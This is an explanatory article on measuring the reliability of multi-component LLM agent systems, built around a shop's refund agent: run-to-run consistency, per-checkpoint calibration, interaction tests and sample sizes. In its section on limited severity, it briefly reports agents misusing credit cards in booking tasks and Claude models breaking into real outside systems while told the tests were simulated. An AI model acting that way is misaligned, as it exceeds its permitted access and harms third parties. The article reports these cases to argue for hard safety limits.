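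The design of the metrics explains part of this lag. If an agent used to fail a task in all five runs and now solves it in four, its outcome consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.36, even though any customer would prefer the new agent. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain in *New Paper*, a blog post about the February version, that they built the metrics so that higher accuracy wouldn't automatically raise them. Agents can therefore fail much less often while their overall score improves slowly. The poor discrimination is harder to attribute to the design of the metrics.

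The post also reports outcome consistency of 30% to 75%, but those scores aren't comparable with the tracker's because they use the original formula, which Princeton's *Methodology* page still shows. That formula scored a task 0 unless all its runs agreed, so the older scores are in effect the share of tasks with unanimous results.

### Repeated success

If an agent has a 90% chance of completing a task and its runs are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is

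0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

The agent's chance of succeeding at least once in eight runs is almost 100%. Researchers call this measure pass@k, where k is the number of runs. They call the chance of succeeding in all k runs pass^k, which is the measure that matters to a shop handling eight identical refund requests.

An average of 90% can also come from an agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. That agent succeeds eight times in a row on 90% of tasks. Distinguishing the two agents requires running the same tasks repeatedly.

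Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran each of 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single runs and succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of tasks. If it had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would have succeeded all 20 times on only about 0.03% of them, so its successes must be concentrated on tasks it can do dependably. Qwen3.8-27B was much more erratic, succeeding at least once on 89.4% of tasks but all 20 times on only 10.9%.

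Repeatability can even reverse a ranking. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave coding agents engineering tasks in unfamiliar software, with five runs per task:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with full credit | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Tasks with full credit at least once | 47 | 36 |
| Tasks with full credit all five times | 9 | 15 |

Opus 5.5 has the better average, but GPT-6 Astra is the better choice for a user who gets only one attempt. An agent can also have a stable benchmark score and still be inconsistent on individual tasks. Claude Fable 5.1's scores on individual tasks varied more than any other model's, but its total score was the steadiest from round to round because the rises and falls cancelled out.

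The gap is smaller on some tests. On τ²-bench's customer-service tasks, *GRADUS* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 90% of single runs and in all three runs on 82% of tasks. But *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that of the 24 tasks that passed at least once in five runs, only 12 passed all five times.

Very high accuracy would make most of this unimportant. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time has a 99.2% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Rabanser and colleagues think that high-stakes autonomous work needs between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that language-model agents are on track to reach that.

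### Eight properties of the whole system

The twelve metrics measure an agent as a single unit. A shop that combines a retriever, a verifier and a payment component also needs to know how the parts affect one another and what happens when it changes one.

| Property | Measure for the refund system | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Limited accepted error | Wrong decisions acted on, as a share of all requests and of accepted ones | Published |
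| Calibration at every stage | Gap between confidence and final success, separately at each checkpoint | Published |
| Doubt that survives handoffs | How well the next component can tell doubtful decisions from safe ones | Published |
| Traceable sources | Share of the facts behind a decision that a reviewer can find in a specific record | Synthesis |
| No loss from an added component | Change in accepted error and coverage on the same requests | Synthesis |
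| Stability when a component changes | Share of right decisions that become wrong | Synthesis |
| Recovery from a failure | Share of failures after which the records end up right, and the time this takes | Published |
| Limited severity | Largest loss that a single run can cause | Published |

No single source lists all eight properties. "Published" means earlier work defines the property or argues for measuring it, though the refund measures are adapted from that work. Each of the three marked "synthesis" combines findings from several studies into a requirement that none of those studies states in this form.

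**Limited accepted error.** The shop might allow the system to act on a wrong decision in at most 1% of all requests. In a short cascade, jointly set thresholds can enforce this kind of limit. The shop also needs a limit on the share of accepted decisions that are wrong, because a system that decides few requests itself can meet the first limit even if many of those decisions are wrong.

**Calibration at every stage.** Lin and colleagues define a calibrated estimate of task success as one that is calibrated separately at each checkpoint of a run:

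P(task succeeds | estimate at step t is r) = r, for every step t

Suppose that when a refund agent reports 80% confidence after reading the policy, 90% of refunds succeed, but when it reports 80% confidence just before paying, only 70% do. If both situations are equally common, the pooled scores look perfectly calibrated, even though the agent is overconfident just before paying, when an error costs money. The mix of cases also changes during a run, since simple requests finish early and only difficult ones reach step 15.

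Real agents can fall far short of this standard. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks had an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of their runs succeeded. At the end, their average confidence was still 65%.

**Components should pass on their uncertainty with their results.** The payment component should be able to distinguish an "eligible" result with 52% confidence from one with 98%. The shop could check this by adapting the test by Shi and colleagues, using pairs of requests that differ only in their confidence. Ordinary interface checks don't cover this. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* requires, among other things, that one agent's output meet all the next agent's input requirements, but correctly formatted output can meet that condition even when the decision was nearly a tie.

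**Sources should be traceable.** In the headphones case, a reviewer should be able to find the order record and the exact version of the policy that the agent read. As with saved notes, the shop should also be able to trace from a faulty policy page to every refund that relied on it.

**Adding a component should not make the system less reliable.** An extra reviewer can do this when decisions are made by majority vote. Suppose three reviewers make independent errors on 2%, 10% and 40% of refunds. Their majority decision is wrong 4.8% of the time, compared with 2% for the best reviewer alone.

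Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, found a similar pattern in a system that reads hazard statements from chemical safety pages. On substances with several statements, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash made seven in 69, and the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B made 30 in 70. A majority vote of the three made one error in 70. The vote protected against the weaker models' errors, but the test covered only nine substances in total, too few to show whether the vote or GPT-5-mini was more reliable.

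The part that combines the answers can fail too. If V is its failure rate and Φ the chance that at least two agents are wrong, the whole system fails at a rate of

V + (1 − V) · Φ

so no number of extra agents can bring the rate below V. Tunctürk and colleagues estimate that a vote counter with a 5% failure rate would erase most of the vote's advantage over the middle model.

**Stability when a component changes.** Suppose the shop replaces its verifier, and the system still decides 950 of 1,000 test requests correctly. The new version may have fixed 40 old errors and introduced 40 new ones, so 80 customers would get a different decision. The shop should count the new errors separately from the fixes, since a rule against any changed decision would also block improvements. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* recommends retesting every dimension after an update, because accuracy alone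 can miss such changes.

A combined system needs to **recover from failures**. If the payment service sends a refund and then times out, an agent that retries without checking the payment record will pay twice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting both how often a system recovers and its "time to safety", which in this case could be the time until the system has either confirmed one payment or blocked any more.

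Evidence conflicts on how well agents recover. Fault robustness on Princeton's tracker is close to 1 for most models. But in Li and colleagues' business tasks, an average of 80% of failures across 14 models mainly involved tool errors, failed preconditions or unsuccessful lookups that the agent didn't recover from.

The Princeton test seems much milder. It injects faults into 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode the test program then retries each failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only about 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 2% of calls would reach the agent as failures. Retrying doesn't help when the agent has looked up the wrong order.

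After any recovery, an agent's state must still meet the requirements of the next agent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* makes this a formal condition for combining agents. For example, if the policy search goes down and the refund agent uses a copy of the policy saved last year, it may recover by its own standards but still give the payment component an outdated rule.

**Limited severity.** A low error rate doesn't limit the damage from one error. With 95% confidence, 1,000 test runs without a severe mistake rule out only severe-mistake rates above about 0.3%. The shop therefore needs a limit that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, such as a payment tool that rejects any refund above the price of the order.

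Success rates can also miss harmful actions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found from agents' logs that some had misused credit cards in flight-booking tasks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes Claude models that broke into real outside systems during tests in which they had been told everything was simulated. A severity limit must therefore hold even when an agent is wrong about what its actions can affect.

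### Where the properties conflict

A stricter limit on accepted errors usually lowers coverage, as it did in the BalanceRAG tests. A shop that sets a maximum error rate should therefore also set a minimum coverage, and accept that there may be no available system that meets both.

Consistent resource use can conflict with adapting effort to the case. Suppose the refund agent finds the right policy page at once in one run and pays after four tool calls. In another run, it finds an old page first, notices the date, searches again and pays after 12 calls. The average is eight calls and the standard deviation is four, so the relative variation is 0.5 and resource consistency is e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61. The agent scores lower because it corrected itself. Using more calls on hard requests than on easy ones doesn't lower the score, because the metric compares runs of the same task. For refunds, it makes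 more sense to require the same decision each time and cap the number of calls than to require the same number of calls in every run.

Variation between runs can also be useful. A shop with a very good verifier could draft several decisions and keep one that passes, and an agent with Opus 5.5's breadth would then be the better choice. Consistency also makes checking for agreement among samples less effective at catching errors, because a consistent agent's samples can agree on the same mistake.

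*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* keeps the measures separate and sets a minimum standard for each before testing begins. Combining them into one score would hide how the conflicts between them were settled. The refund shop could require at most 1% accepted errors, at least 60% coverage and no refund above the order's price, then choose the cheapest system that meets all three requirements.

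The minimums should be stricter when the agent does more alone. If an employee approves every refund, an agent that is right 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may still save work. The same agent would be a poor choice for issuing refunds on its own.

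## Tests that would show the combination works

Published scores for the individual parts of a shop's refund agent don't show whether the whole system is reliable. Researchers usually measure calibration on questions with known answers, routing by accuracy at a given cost, retrieval by whether the right pages turn up, and task success by the final state of a simulated database. Because these tests use different data, they can't show whether confidence scores are misleading on the same requests where the search fails or the router picks the wrong model.

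Benchmarks made for agents have the same gap. Lin and colleagues describe one, URAG, that measures how retrieval changes uncertainty, but only on short runs. Another, MIRAGE-Bench, traces invented content to particular components but doesn't test whether a confidence score would have predicted it. Lin and colleagues found no consistently recorded collection of agent runs from several domains on which researchers could compare confidence estimators.

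One benchmark can't replace the others either. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed 60,112 results from six models, four scaffolds (the prompts and code around a model) and four benchmarks. The choice of scaffold alone explained 0.5% of the variation in results, and its pairing with the benchmark explained another 1.5%. Both shares are small, but the second is three times the first, so a scaffold that looks safer on one benchmark may look less safe on another.

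### Confidence at every checkpoint

Lin and colleagues' own test comes closest to measuring confidence as a live system would use it. After every step, the agent states the chance that the whole task will succeed. Their measure, trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), compares each of these statements with the final outcome of the run:

TC-ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |success rateₘ − average confidenceₘ|

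This is ordinary ECE, except that n counts checkpoints instead of answers. A refund that fails after five steps adds five checkpoints, all with the outcome 0. Only the final outcome needs a label, so a shop could calculate TC-ECE from completed refunds if the agent had stated its confidence at each step.

Lin and colleagues applied the measure to four models. Two answered HotpotQA questions in at most six steps, and two did ALFWorld's household chores in at most 50. The gaps in this table are average stated confidence minus the actual success rate, so a positive gap means overconfidence:

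| Model and task | Runs | Success | TC-ECE | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 300 | 65.7% | 0.125 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 300 | 71.7% | 0.248 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 512 | 51.4% | 0.209 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 416 | 31.7% | 0.650 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four agents were badly overconfident late in their runs, when the refund agent would be about to pay, though Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. A score pooled across steps can miss this overconfidence. Qwen2.5-32B was underconfident by 17 percentage points at the first step and overconfident by 32 points at the sixth. Recalibrating all its steps together cut TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

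The researchers also compared the agents' confidence with a guess based only on the step number. On ALFWorld, the step number ranked checkpoints by eventual success much better than confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.755 against 0.533 for Qwen and 0.768 against 0.293 for Llama, whose confidence was worse than random. The step number works well on ALFWorld because successful runs finish early, while failing ones continue towards the 50-step limit. On HotpotQA, Gemini's confidence clearly beat the step number, which was no better than chance. For Qwen2.5-32B, the difference was too small to be sure of.

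A team should make this comparison before adopting a more elaborate estimator. The step-number guess must use only information available during the run. When Lin and colleagues also gave it each run's final length, its AUROC on HotpotQA rose from 0.562 to 0.645, but that length is available only after the run ends.

The long runs used two small open models, so they are weak evidence of how current frontier agents behave over 50 steps. None of the four agents had a separate verifier or router.

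### A predictor applied to new agents

A component that works with one agent may fail with another. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tests this with a predictor that reads the beginning of a coding agent's run. The predictor stops the run once it is at least 95% confident of success or failure, which saves the remaining steps.

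Cao used 4,989 runs by ten agents on the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, training the predictor on nine agents and applying it to the tenth, and repeated this for each agent. The predictor stopped 2,822 runs early, and its predictions were correct for 93% of them. In a second experiment, Cao left out two agents at a time and applied the same predictor to both, so that differences between them couldn't come from retraining. After a correction for the agents' different success rates, the typical difference in calibration between two agents was 1.8 percentage points for predictions of success and 3.9 for predictions of failure. Both were below the 5-point threshold Cao had set in advance as evidence of a broad problem.

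Two large errors persisted, however. The predictor's average confidence was about 97% on the GPT-5-mini runs it classified as successful, but only 78% of those runs succeeded. Its predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 were also overconfident, by about 11 percentage points. A threshold that looks safe on average can therefore be unsafe for a particular agent.

Cao couldn't confirm either error on a second benchmark, TerminalBench. The predictor never declared a GPT-5-mini run successful there, and it predicted failure for Claude Opus 4.6 only 45 times, too few to show whether the other error remained. The lesson for the refund shop is to retest its monitor whenever it changes the agent.

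### Recovery from the same failure

A test that compares ways of recovering should start each one from the same failure. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) saved 12 points at which agents had gone wrong on command-line tasks. Three GPT-5.6 models then continued from each point by trying again, checking the work so far, or handing over to a replacement agent. Each model made eight attempts per option at each point, for a total of 864 runs.

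Such a test is often judged by whether separate sets of attempts pick the same best option, but they can agree even when that option rarely succeeds. For the model Luna, sets with one attempt per option agreed 85.4% of the time, yet the chosen options succeeded in only 1.4% of new attempts. The sets agreed because all three options had failed, which left them tied for best.

Xu and colleagues prove that this problem doesn't depend on a particular benchmark. Two options with success rates of 90% and 80% produce the same pattern of winners as two with rates of 20% and 10%. A test must therefore report how often each option succeeds as well as which one wins.

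The experiment can't show which option a shop should use. The model failed to follow the recovery procedure in 487 of the 864 runs, so the low success rates partly reflect that failure. A separate set of planning tasks, where success was much more common, was more useful. In all six comparisons, always checking the work did at least as well as picking whichever option had scored best in one trial, although the differences could be noise. Any test of a router should include a fixed rule, such as always checking, for comparison.

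### Measuring an interaction

None of these three tests shows whether two abilities work well together. For that, a test has to measure the system with neither ability, with each one alone and with both. Suppose the refund agent gets these results:

| | No verification | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 60% | 68% |
| Retrieval | 70% | 72% |

The interaction is the gain from the pair minus the sum of the separate gains:

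interaction = both − retrieval alone − verification alone + neither

= 72 − 70 − 68 + 60 = −6 points

Retrieval adds 10 points and verification adds 8, so simple addition predicts 78%. The pair reaches only 72%.

Two of the six missing points are expected, because some failures can be fixed by either ability. Retrieval fixes a quarter of the original failures and verification fixes a fifth. If each fixed the same share of the failures that the other left, 40% × 0.75 × 0.80 = 24% of requests would still fail, for a success rate of 76%. The other four points suggest that the two abilities tend to fix the same failures or interfere with each other. The pair is still better than either ability alone, but the shop has to decide whether a gain of two points over retrieval alone is worth the cost of verification.

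Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, found a real case much like this one. GPT-5.2 translated 400 mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It could look up names in Lean's mathematical library, get error messages from the Lean compiler, or do both:

| | No compiler feedback | Compiler feedback |
|---|---|---|
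| No search | 19.75% | 61.25% |
| Search | 33.00% | 62.00% |

The interaction is −12.5 points here, and −11.1 averaged over versions with and without a third tool. If each ability fixed its usual share of the remaining failures, the pair would reach about 68% instead of 62%. Zhang and colleagues point out that both abilities used the same installed library, so an error message often revealed what a search would have found. Adding search to compiler feedback cut compiler runs by 30%, but the added lookups outnumbered the compiler runs saved.

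The parts of a combination don't always interact strongly. Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, tested all 16 combinations of three retrieval features and a check for missing parts of the answer. Two models each answered 24 questions about long public documents, and another model graded the answers from 1 to 5. The check alone raised the average grade from 3.60 to 4.31. The three retrieval features together raised it to 4.11, and all four features raised it to 4.35.

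The largest interaction was between the check and a method that finds pages through the table of contents. The check added 0.51 without that method and 0.27 with it, an interaction of −0.24 by the formula above. (Chong halves this figure, a common convention.) When two other models graded the answers, the interaction shrank by about 40% and could have been zero. Otherwise, the features' gains roughly added up. The comparison didn't hold running time equal, though, because combinations with the check averaged 210 seconds and the others 92.

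Adding abilities can also make a system worse. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 of 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five abilities. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, it got 43% right with the best three-ability combination and 24% with all five. The harm almost disappeared with a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 0.396 with tools alone and 0.398 with all five. Even for the small model on HotpotQA, adding up the abilities' separate effects explained 92% of the variation between combinations.

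Liu concludes that some smaller combination always matches or beats the full set. That comparison is biased towards the smaller combinations, because the best of 31 can win partly by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the result for tools alone, which comes from ten repetitions on HotpotQA, but most of the other results come from a single repetition.

### A full test of the refund agent

The test described here is a synthesis. Its parts come from several studies, but none of those studies has run all of it. It switches each of the four abilities on and off, which gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the refund system:

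| Ability | On | Off |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The agent's own scores decide when to search, escalate or abstain | Scores drawn at random from past cases make those decisions |
| Verification | A separate component checks each decision before payment | No separate check |
| Routing | Some requests go to a stronger model | One model handles every request |
| Retrieval | The agent can search the shop's policies | The agent has only a short policy summary |

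Random scores are a better comparison than no scores. If the agent searches on 40% of requests with its own scores, it should also search on about 40% with random scores. Any difference in accuracy then comes from which requests it searches on. Sah and colleagues used a similar control for searches and built it from stored answers, so it needed no extra model calls. The same control works for escalations to a stronger model.

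Retrieval needs its own control, since adding even irrelevant text can change an agent's behavior. *COUNTERMEM* (2026), a study of agent memory, gives the agent records that belong to other decisions. The refund shop could likewise supply policy pages retrieved for a different customer's request. If those pages help as much as the right ones, the benefit doesn't come from the pages' contents.

Every version should also have the same budget per request, say 10 cents. Otherwise, the full system might win only because it used more computation. The simpler versions can spend any leftover money on extra drafts and choose among them. *COUNTERMEM* has a control of this kind, in which the agent without memory drafts five candidate actions and a model picks one.

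The shop would then test the full system and its strongest rivals under harder conditions. It could replace the verifier or the main model and run the same requests twice, once with the old thresholds and once with retuned ones. This would show how much the change hurts performance and how much of that loss retuning recovers.

The shop should next introduce deliberate faults, such as an outdated policy page, a payment that goes through before the service times out, or a confident but wrong message from another agent. It should confirm that each fault reaches the agent, because an automatic retry could clear it first. It should also save the state just before each fault, so that every version starts from the same point, and record which saved state each result belongs to. When Xu and colleagues shuffled these records in a small archive of runs with injected faults, 8% to 13% of their conclusions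 changed.

The shop should also change the data, for example by adding a new product category or revising its returns policy, while leaving the thresholds alone. It should run each request several times. Five runs of one request don't count as five independent requests, so the shop has to group them when it calculates any margin of error.

The results for each version should include accepted errors as a share of all requests and of accepted requests, along with coverage, cost and the severity of mistakes. A useful change can have little effect on the success rate. In *Soteria* (2026), checking an agent's plans on airline customer-service tasks raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate only from 44% to 46%, but cut rule violations from 13 to 10. Adding simpler plans and a monitor that enforces the rules while the agent runs reduced violations to zero and raised the success rate to 60%.

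### How many runs are enough

Suppose the shop wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of accepted refunds are wrong. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent accepted runs would be 0.99ⁿ. This has to be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 299

About 300 accepted runs without an error are therefore enough. At 60% coverage, the shop would need around 500 requests to get them. One error raises the requirement to about 470 accepted runs, and two raise it to about 630. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 accepted runs without an error.

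A good system can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without an error. The shop should therefore plan for more runs and decide in advance how many errors it will allow.

The shop should also choose one of the 16 versions before running this test, and then test it on new requests. If it tested all 16 and kept whichever passed, there would be a 56% chance that at least one passed by luck, assuming every version had a true error rate of 1% and their results were independent.

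Detecting an interaction takes more data, because each estimate combines the random variation in four success rates. With rates like those in the worked example, an interaction of −6 points takes about 1,900 runs per rate for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level. In the full test, each of those rates combines results from four of the 16 versions, so about 475 requests per version would be enough, or 7,600 runs in total. The same runs would measure all six pairs of abilities. Giving every version the same requests should reduce the number needed.

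### Results that would count against integration

Before the test, the shop should write down what results would make it reject the full system. The clearest reason would be a simpler version with the same budget that had no more accepted errors, no more severe mistakes and at least the same coverage. The best of the 15 simpler versions might score well partly by luck, so the shop could pick it using half the requests and compare it with the full system on the other half. The shop also has to decide how small a difference to ignore, because no finite test can prove that two systems are exactly equal.

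If the system does just as well with random confidence scores, the gains come from the extra searches, checks and stronger models, and the shop can use a fixed rule instead. If the full system does better than the simpler versions only until someone changes the verifier or the policy, the shop would have to include the retuning needed after every change in the comparison.

Two abilities can overlap enough to produce a negative interaction and still be worth combining, as when the pair scores 72% and the better ability alone scores 70%. The results would count against combining them if the pair did worse than the better ability alone, or if the gain were too small to justify the extra resources.

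### The objection that this costs too much

Running 7,600 tests would cost roughly $1,100 to $8,000 at the prices King and colleagues reported, from 15 cents to just over a dollar per run. A small team may reasonably find that too expensive, but if the shop handles 10,000 refunds a month and a wrong payment costs $80, cutting wrong payments by one percentage point saves $8,000 a month.

Labels may be the bigger expense. A simulator can compare the final records with the right answer automatically, but a person has to check real requests. At five minutes each, 500 requests would take about 42 hours. Some improvements need far fewer labels. On HotpotQA, Lin and colleagues found that 25 labelled runs improved calibration about three quarters of the time and 200 almost always did, though more labels didn't improve the ranking.

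A shop can also start by testing fewer combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) planned its main comparison around eight of the 16 combinations of four components, chosen so that interactions between pairs don't distort the estimates of each component's own effect. But with only these eight, the shop can't tell some interactions apart. For example, an overlap between retrieval and verification would look the same as one between confidence and routing. If the results suggest an interaction, the shop can run the other eight combinations to find out which pair is responsible.

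Testing becomes impractical for very rare disasters. Showing that fewer than one refund in 10,000 causes a severe loss would take about 30,000 runs with no severe losses, and the next policy change could make the result out of date. A hard limit in the payment tool is more practical for those cases.
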